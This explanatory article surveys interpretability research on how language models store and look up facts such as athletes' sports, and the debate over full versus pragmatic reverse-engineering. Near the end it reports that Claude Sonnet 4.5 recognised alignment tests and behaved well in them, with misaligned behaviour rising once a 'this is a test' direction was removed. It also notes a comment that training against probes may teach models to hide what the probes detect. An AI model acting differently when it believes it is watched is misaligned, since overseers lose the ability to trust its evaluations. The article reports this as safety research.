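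### Memorisation with rules of thumb

Few real tasks are pure memorisation. To form English plurals, a model can add "s" and be right most of the time, but it has to memorise exceptions such as "children". Google DeepMind called this memorisation with rules of thumb. The rule depends on relevant macrofeatures, which researchers can look for inside the model, but the model still has to look up the exceptions.

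Athletes' sports belong in this middle category. The last token of a name gives some information about the sport, and the model may also use the name's cultural origin. The team set these clues aside because the model did much better than the team thought they could explain. The earlier probe results support that judgement, since a linear probe on the summed name tokens did far worse on unseen names than the five layers did on known ones. The comparison is rough, because a linear probe would miss any non-linear rule of thumb.

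One fact can also help predict another. The team gave the example of a set of coloured shapes in which nearly all blue points are circles and nearly all red points are crosses. Neither property follows a rule, but a network can use less capacity by storing them together than by storing them separately. Facts about athletes are related in the same way, since anyone who plays for the Chicago Bulls plays basketball. A study of only how a model recalls an athlete's sport would largely miss this structure.

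### Writing the weights by hand

Researchers can also test whether a lookup has an explanation by building the lookup themselves. If they understand how a network stores facts, they should be able to write its weights without training it. A later group made this a public challenge. The task is pure memorisation, in which the network receives two tokens and must output a label that the group assigned at random.

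They first trained many variants of a one-layer transformer to see which parts mattered. Adding an MLP layer let a network learn between 60% and 373% more facts, a much larger effect than any other change. Networks did as well or better when attention was replaced with a separate embedding table for each position and the two resulting vectors were added together. A two-token name also reaches the lookup layers in Pythia as a sum of two vectors.

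The group's solution assigns a set of neurons to each label and sets their input weights so that none of them activates when that label is correct. In the earlier example with four names, one "basketball" neuron gives a weight of +1 to Michael and Duncan and −1 to Tim and Jordan. Its input is 0 for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, 2 for Michael Duncan and −2 for Tim Jordan. After ReLU, only Michael Duncan activates it. A second neuron with the opposite weights responds only to Tim Jordan. If both neurons lower the score for basketball, the real players keep a score of 0 and the false pairings fall to −2. No single neuron could do this, for the reason given in the previous section. In the full design, labels have to share neurons because there are too many labels for a network to give each its own set.

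At 90% accuracy, the number of facts the hand-written networks can hold grows with the model's dimension to the power of 1.93, almost as fast as the 1.97 for trained networks. But trained networks hold about 9.7 times as many facts. Training the output weights and writing only the input weights by hand reduces that gap to 3.5 times. If the network must get every fact right, the fully hand-written version falls further behind as models grow.

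The trained networks also seem to store facts differently, as patterns of active neurons, whereas the hand-written ones use patterns of inactive neurons. The hand-written input weights take only the values −1, 0 and 1. Networks trained on the same number of facts had weights in three rough clusters, but the weights were much more spread out in networks trained on as many facts as they could hold. The group noted that even equal performance would not prove that its design explains the trained networks, since several algorithms might store facts equally well.

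### An MLP as a sum over stored facts

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, took a more mathematical route. They proved that an MLP can be rewritten as a Hebbian memory, a system that stores associations by adding up products of paired vectors. Let φ(x) be the activations of the neurons for input x, and B the output weights, so that MLP(x) = Bφ(x). Take F stored inputs x₁, …, x_F with outputs yᵢ, and let C be the average of φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ. If C has an inverse, the similarity between a stored input and a new input z can be defined as

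K(xᵢ, z) = φ(xᵢ)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(z)

The MLP's output is then the average of the stored outputs, weighted by similarity:

(1/F) Σ yᵢ K(xᵢ, z) = B C C⁻¹ φ(z) = Bφ(z) = MLP(z)

On its own, the theorem restates the table in a convenient form. It does not explain how the network recalls facts, though it can look like a description of the network comparing a new input with everything it has stored and combining the answers. The proof assumes nothing about training or facts, so the theorem also holds for an MLP with random weights, and the outputs yᵢ are whatever the MLP already produces. The theorem would not apply to a Pythia layer with only the athletes as stored inputs, because C has no inverse when there are fewer inputs (1,500) than neurons (about 10,000).

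The construction that Garcia and colleagues built on the theorem explains more. Each fact pairs a key vector kᵢ, which represents the entity, with a value vector vᵢ, which represents the answer. The first set of weights is random, and a formula gives the second. The resulting MLP approximately computes

output(z) = Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · z)²

The square makes the lookup possible. Suppose the vectors for the four name parts are orthogonal, and each full name's vector is the sum of its two parts, scaled to length 1. Michael Duncan then has an overlap of ½ with Michael Jordan and ½ with Tim Duncan. Without the square, these add up to a basketball score of 1, the same as a real player's. Squaring each overlap first lowers Michael Duncan's score to ¼ + ¼ = ½, while Michael Jordan's stays at 1.

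The lead of the right answer over a wrong one has two parts. The signal comes from the fact the model is trying to recall, and the cross-talk comes from all the others. When keys and values are spread evenly in all directions, the smallest lead is at least

1 − c√(F log F / md)

for m neurons, vectors of dimension d and some constant c. The number of parameters W is proportional to md, so recall works as long as F log F stays below some fixed fraction of W. The network can therefore store on the order of W/log W facts. No network can improve on this rate if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, because choosing among F answers takes about log F bits for each fact. Names that share tokens have overlapping keys, which increases the cross-talk and the number of parameters required.

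These results explain why an MLP can hold so many facts and which facts it is likely to confuse. It is less clear how closely they describe trained networks. The best version of the construction needs about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained MLP to store the same number of facts. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) had already matched the growth rate of trained MLPs with a different design, which maps each key to a compressed version of the answer that a linear layer then expands. The organisers of the hand-coding challenge thought this design very unlike anything training would produce. The similar growth rates of these two mechanisms suggest that capacity alone cannot identify the mechanism a trained model uses.

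A lookup table can be useful even if nobody can interpret it. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to answer questions about books and their authors using facts stored in a separate, frozen MLP. To edit the facts, they trained a new MLP on the corrected list and swapped it in. With 10% of the facts changed, the model's predictions of other text became only slightly worse. It scored 0.999 on a measure that combines correct edits, unchanged other facts and correct answers to rephrased questions, while the best existing editing method scored 0.550. The swap was possible because the researchers had kept the facts in a separate MLP from the start. In Pythia, the five lookup layers also hold many other kinds of information, and nobody has a full list of it.

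### Facts in the embeddings

In the accounts so far, the MLP holds the facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reports a different arrangement in small transformers trained on random facts about 4,096 subjects, each with up to 16 relations such as "birthplace" or "occupation". When the model could learn its own embeddings, each subject's vector became a sum of the vectors for all its answers, and the MLP learned to pick out the answer for the relation being queried.

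To check whether the MLP had simply memorised a list of answers, the researchers froze it and replaced every fact with a new random one. They then calculated new subject embeddings that encoded the new facts in the same way as before. The MLP answered many of the questions correctly without retraining, so it had learned a general method of selection. When the researchers instead fixed the embeddings at random values, the model could still memorise the facts, but it needed larger vectors and had to store the facts in its other weights.

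The mistakes made by models that were too small fit this account. Between 78% and 84% of their errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, as if the model had looked up the right person but the wrong attribute.

This is real structure that people can understand, even in a task of pure memorisation. But the lookup table remains, with the facts now stored in the embedding table. Ravfogel and colleagues note that the total number of parameters stays similar.

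Names made of shared tokens are a harder case than the subjects in the experiment, which each had their own token. Adding up facts stored under "Michael" and "Jordan" would not separate Michael Jordan from false pairings of first and last names, so the five MLP layers first have to build a vector for the whole name. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the structure may emerge only in intermediate layers for such entities. In five real language models, they tested how well linear probes could read facts from the last token of the subject. For people, the score was 0.44 at the input and 0.69 at the best layer, on a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranks first.

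Geometric recall is therefore a better description of what happens after the lookup in Pythia, when attention heads extract the sport from the multi-token embedding. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that attention heads can do the selecting without an MLP, which fits this description well. How the early layers build that embedding remains unexplained. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found that models reassemble split words in two stages. Attention brings in a signal from the earlier pieces, then an MLP combines it with the last piece. The method requires words that also exist as single tokens, so it cannot show whether names such as Michael Jordan follow the same pattern.

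### Recall as a single step

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives a much simpler account that is accessible to philosophers. A network multiplies vectors by matrices, and each multiplication can be read in two ways. In feature combination, many inputs jointly produce one output, as when edges make up a circle. In feature recall, one input triggers a stored set of outputs. In Beckmann's idealised example, the first half of an MLP layer combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into a "Michael Jordan" feature, and the second half recalls "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) simplifies further, describing how a single weight could link "Golden Gate Bridge" to "in San Francisco".

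Both accounts cite the DeepMind study, which supports the claim that MLP layers look up facts but counts against the idea that one layer does so in a single step. Pythia mostly combines the two names before the neurons that write the sport, and the five layers depend on one another. Beckmann correctly points out that a matrix can link directions just as well as it links single neurons. This answers the worry that models spread features over many neurons, but not the evidence that the lookup involves five layers.

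The two readings are also mathematically equivalent, since every matrix multiplication allows both. Beckmann acknowledges this and proposes a measure that might tell them apart. It divides the largest weight leading into an output feature by the sum of all such weights, ignoring signs. If one input has a weight of 9 and two others have 0.5 each, the ratio is 0.9, which suggests recall. Four equal weights give 0.25, which suggests combination. The measure has to use weights between meaningful features, because a single neuron rarely corresponds to one feature. Beckmann has not yet tested it on a trained model, and the DeepMind team could not find such features in Pythia's lookup layers.

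## What an unexplained lookup means for interpreting larger models

Nanda and colleagues recommended leaving the lookup as a black box and studying the multi-token embedding that comes out of the early MLP layers, and how later layers use it. Researchers already treat the token embedding table this way. They ask what the vector for " Jordan" represents without expecting to find an algorithm behind it. A lookup table of known entities' names is also much shorter than one for a whole language model, which could in principle map every possible text to the next token but would be far too large to be useful.

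The team took its failure as meaningful evidence against the goal of fully reverse-engineering a model. But it did not become much more pessimistic about using interpretability for safety, because it expected such work to examine a few crucial parts of a model closely and leave many others as black boxes.

This advice assumes that the lookup works mostly from nearby tokens, that researchers can find out what it adds, and that the computation they care about happens later. It also extrapolates from athletes to other entities. The team expected more complex recall, such as questions that chain several facts, to work differently.

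### Nearby tokens

If a name's vector depended on all the text before it, the black box would have too many possible inputs to list. In their fifth post, the team tested how much earlier text matters, using passages from the Pile, a large public collection of training text. They ran each passage through the model in full, and again with only the last few tokens. After each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the two residual stream vectors at the same token. They first subtracted the average vector over all tokens, because this shared part makes any two vectors look alike.

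With five tokens of context, the similarity was highest in the earliest layers, fell gradually until about layer 10 and then roughly levelled off. It was below 1 even at the start, and ten tokens of context did not usually bring it close to 1. These gaps are larger than they look, since a similarity of 0.9 accounts for only 0.9² = 81% of a vector's squared length. Keeping only the current token gave a much lower similarity, even just after layer 0, so the early layers use neighbouring tokens. The team called this pattern a soft specialisation in local processing.

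The result was much clearer for the kind of token that ends a name. With ten tokens of context, similarity after layer 0 was extremely high for tokens made up of letters, excluding common words such as "the" and "of". It was lower for those common words and lower still for punctuation, which may carry summaries of earlier text. Since the lookup also works on a name with no prompt around it, the assumption seems fairly safe for names, though not for everything the early layers do.

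A reader objected that the graph showed no specialisation between layers. The curves for five and ten tokens fell in almost the same places, starting at the first layer, as if the model brought in nearer and more distant context together. The team replied that five and ten tokens both count as short-range, and that its claim was about early layers attending less often to tokens 100 positions back. The reader then asked why the team had not tested longer contexts, and suggested measuring directly how far back each attention head attends. The objection is fair, because the post's own example of distant context was "more than 10 tokens back".

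Some names also need context to show who is meant, since more than one well-known person is called Michael Jordan. The team guessed that the model either ignores the less famous one or looks up a combined vector and separates the two later. In the second case, the output of the black box does not yet represent a single person.

### A list of what the lookup adds

The team acknowledged that without understanding the mechanism, it may be hard to verify that one has found every fact the MLP layers add. They suggested checking how much of the model's performance on representative text the known facts explain. This would show how much is missing but not what. A rare fact also has almost no effect on average performance, even if it is the one a safety researcher most needs to find.

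Some memorised content may not fit into a list of attributes. One reader cited canary strings, unique sequences that people place in datasets to check later whether a model trained on that data. Some language models can reproduce these strings. A canary string shares no property like "plays basketball" with other strings, so researchers have no obvious attribute to probe for. The reader hoped that researchers could still recognise the circuits that use stored facts without knowing every fact or how the model retrieves it.

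It is also hard to tell from a model's output whether a fact has been erased. Another reader proposed retraining the five layers to change one athlete's sport and then checking which weights had changed. Someone replied that training might leave the old fact in place and add a new one in another layer that cancels it, and the model would give the same answers as if the old fact had been erased.

### Recall and reasoning

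The team expected most safety-relevant computation to happen in the middle and late layers. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) tested whether recall and reasoning use different components. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions, identified the layers, heads and neurons that responded more to one kind than the other, and then disabled those components.

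| What the researchers disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components | −2% | −2% |

This is evidence that recall and reasoning are partly separable, but it is much weaker evidence about where each one happens. Fartale and colleagues describe early layers as specialised in recall and late layers as specialised in reasoning. Yet the layers consistently specialised in reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, and the recall layers ranged from 3 to 25. The abstract reports the same pattern in three model families, but the experiments cover one model, and the conclusion leaves Llama and Mistral to future work. The researchers also recorded activations only at the last token of each prompt, whereas the lookup in Pythia happens at the last token of the name.

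*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* separates memorisation from reasoning in another way, by decomposing the weights by loss curvature. Its method suppressed a chosen set of memorised passages about as well as BSN, a method designed to suppress that set, and removed far more memorised text outside it. But Goodfire's *Understanding memorization via loss curvature* describes a spectrum from pure memorisation to logical reasoning, with factual recall and arithmetic in between. Treating recall as a storage step that reasoning merely draws on is therefore a simplification.

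The boundary is least clear when a question chains facts. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model has to recall the state and then its capital. Arora and colleagues studied such questions in Llama 3.1 8B and found small sets of neurons that encode the intermediate steps, such as mapping a city to its state. Steering these neurons changed the model's answer. The second recall starts from a state that does not appear in the prompt, so a black box around the lookup of names would not contain that second recall.

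### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Nanda and colleagues did most of their work before sparse autoencoders became popular, and said they would probably try them if they were starting again. They did not expect autoencoders to solve the problem, because an autoencoder describes what a layer represents, and they wanted to know how the layer's weights compute it. Suppose an autoencoder shows that a layer's input is the sum of a "first name is Michael" direction and a "surname is Jordan" direction. Each neuron receives a contribution from both, and the GELU of a sum is not the sum of the GELUs, so one feature's effect on a neuron depends on the neuron's other inputs. A feature that matched a single neuron would involve only one GELU, but if the features are spread over the whole layer, one has to understand every neuron to follow the step from input to output.

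An autoencoder would most likely find features for the first name, the surname and the sport, which the team already knew about. A very wide autoencoder might also find a feature for "is Michael Jordan", but this would not explain how the weights produce it. A sport feature that appeared suddenly at one layer would have been a useful clue, but the team did not expect one because its probes had already shown the sport emerging gradually.

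### Attribution graphs

Transcoders deal with the GELU problem by replacing the MLP layer. A transcoder learns to produce the same output as the layer from the same input, using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has its own non-linear unit, so it can be read like a neuron. Researchers at Anthropic used a cross-layer version to build attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt affect each other and the answer. In this version, a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

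One of their test prompts was "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which their 18-layer model completed with "basketball" with 65% confidence. The graph had two main paths. One ran from "plays" and "sport" to features that raise the scores of many sports. The other ran from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities to features for basketball, which raised the score for basketball and lowered it for football. Suppressing the start of either path had a large effect on the answer but a smaller one on the other path, as expected if the two run in parallel. This agrees well with the earlier accounts of how Pythia reads out the sport.

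The lookup itself was much less tidy. On the token "Jordan", the researchers found features sensitive to "Michael", a feature in layer 1 that already identified the full name, features for other celebrities, and features that fired on both Michael Jordan and unrelated things, including one that responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. The researchers grouped all of them by hand into a single box and noted that the mechanisms involved seemed complex, as the DeepMind team had observed. The graph therefore follows the advice to treat the lookup as a black box, even though its features come from a more readable substitute.

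The layer 1 feature looks like an AND gate for the full name, but it is part of the transcoder, not the original model. A cross-layer feature can write to many layers at once, so this one could represent computation that the original model spreads over several layers.

The same tool gave a more readable account of addition, which poses the same problem as names. A single feature that fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3 must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, just as a linear basketball detector cannot accept the real players and reject both false pairings. Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore needs an intermediate step, which the researchers could identify. For 36 + 59, some features detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, while others tracked the rough size of the two numbers. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The intermediate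 features make sense because many sums share a last digit. This supports the argument that a lookup is readable when its inputs share relevant properties, which athletes' names mostly lack.

Each graph also covers only one prompt. Describing how a model stores facts about all the athletes it knows would require the connections between features across all inputs. The researchers found that many of the strongest connections join features that are never active together, so they don't affect the model's behavior. Weighting the connections by how often the features are active together made them easier to interpret, but this requires statistics from the data as well as the model's weights.

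### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues trace circuits through the model's own neurons instead of a substitute built from learned features. This avoids the uninterpretable error term that learned features leave because they reproduce a layer only approximately. To estimate how much each neuron contributes, the method approximates the model as linear around one input. A neuron in Llama multiplies its input x by a gate σ(x), which the method holds fixed at its value on that input. They then check the circuit in the original model by mean-ablating everything outside it.

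Applied to athletes, the method could show which neurons matter for Michael Jordan, but not why they respond to him. The AND depends on the gate being more open for "Michael Jordan" than for "Michael Smith", and the method takes the gate as given. It would still be a good way to find out whether the lookup involves a few hundred neurons or many thousands, which the DeepMind study left unclear.

### Lookup tables by design

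If early layers mostly act as a lookup table, designers can give the model a real one. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, introduced a module called Engram that does this. At each position it takes the last two and the last three tokens, and several hash functions turn each sequence into row numbers in large tables of learned vectors. The model joins the retrieved vectors into one vector e and multiplies what it adds to the residual stream by a gate between 0 and 1:

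α = σ(norm(h) · norm(We) / √d)

Here h is the current residual stream vector, d is its dimension and W is a learned matrix. The gate closes when the retrieved vector does not fit the context, for example because two unrelated phrases share a row.

Cheng and colleagues argue that ordinary models spend several early layers rebuilding a static lookup table. They reproduce an example from researchers who translated a model's internal vector for the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into text. The translation described a country in the United Kingdom at layers 1 and 2, the title of the Prince of Wales's wife at layer 5, and Diana herself only at layer 6. These intermediate states are meaningful, probably because "Wales" and "Princess of Wales" are themselves things the model has learned about. The DeepMind team found no such meaningful states for athletes.

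Their experiments fit this account:

- In a 12-layer model, a single Engram module worked best at layer 2 and became less useful in deeper layers.
- In a model with 27 billion parameters, the vectors for named entities at layer 5 were most similar to those at about layer 12 of a model without Engram.
- The gate opened at the end of names and set phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".
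- With the tables switched off, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its performance on factual benchmarks but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension.

The last result shows that a model can keep much of its factual knowledge separate from its ability to use a text it is given, at least when the architecture encourages this. The result somewhat overstates the separation, because the model never trained without its tables. Engram also improved scores on a general reasoning benchmark by 5.0 points, compared with 3.4 points on MMLU, a test of knowledge. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the early layers being free to do other work because they no longer have to assemble names. If they are right, the lookup in ordinary models takes up layers that could be used for reasoning.

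Alibaba's Qwen team has since adopted the idea but found weaker support for this explanation. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters and another 51 billion in tables at layer 2. In tests with tables of a fixed size, the loss was 1.541 with the tables at layer 1, 2 or 25, and 1.585 without them. If the tables helped mainly by taking over the early lookup, they should help much less at layer 25. The team chose layer 2 partly because the computer can fetch the table rows while it computes the first layer. When the tables replaced other parameters instead of adding to them, benchmark scores did not clearly improve.

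An explicit table like Engram's makes stored knowledge easier to locate, since anyone can calculate which rows a name uses. But the rows still hold learned vectors that need interpreting, and changing one row may affect other phrases that share it. Engram replaces part of the lookup but does not explain how Pythia's five layers perform it.

### The dispute over full reverse-engineering

In a later review of the series, one of its authors still thought the project had been a good idea but called the results "fairly negative" and said it had taken much longer than it should have. The author valued the circuit analysis, including the use of probes built from a model's own weights, but had seen little work build on it. The project's main effect was to turn the author away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards alternatives such as transcoders. The project also reached a wide audience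 through a video by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown.

The DeepMind interpretability team later made this change of direction official. Nanda (2025) presented the new approach in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and the team set it out at length in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team acknowledged that "in a strictly technical sense" it was giving up on complete reverse-engineering. It now wants researchers to judge their methods by whether they help with a concrete safety task. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarised the more modest aim as detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps.

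The team's leading example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's alignment tests had found no misaligned behaviour, because the model was good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Researchers took a direction for "this is a test" from one pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did not need to know how the model computes that direction, which is the kind of partial understanding the 2023 posts had recommended.

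The same statement also weakens the team's 2023 suggestion to study multi-token embeddings with probes and sparse autoencoders. After spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, the team decided to give them less priority. It had predicted that classifiers built on their features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The team still finds autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's representation of whether it can recall facts about an entity. It reports similar strengths and weaknesses for transcoders.

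*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by an OpenAI researcher, defends the original goal. It compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger can reveal mistaken assumptions the programmer did not know about. It also argues that methods nobody fully understands may stop working without warning when AI systems change.

As evidence of progress, the essay describes models trained from scratch to have sparse circuits. In these models, half a dozen neurons and attention channels can explain behaviours about as complex as one that required more than two dozen whole attention heads in a 2022 study. But the task in that study, working out which person in a sentence receives something, follows a rule. The example therefore provides little evidence about memorised facts, for which a sparse, readable layout might need close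 to one neuron per entity. The essay also acknowledges that neurons picked at random from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits.

One commenter replied that full understanding is probably unattainable because AI systems absorb so much detail from the world. A lookup table with tens of thousands of facts is one example. Even a complete answer to one question would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. Another commenter defended the ambitious approach, arguing that training a model against a partial signal, such as a probe, encourages it to hide what the probe detects, and that a deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

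The disagreement is also about how to choose research. A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody can predict the uses of the most important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its expected applications. The DeepMind team agrees that part of the field should do research purely out of curiosity, but expects too many researchers to choose it. The team finds it hard to tell whether too many will also choose full reverse-engineering, which it regards as one bet among many. In 2023, it asked others to look for a concrete example of a real task that interpretability could help with only if researchers understood a computation as entangled as this lookup.
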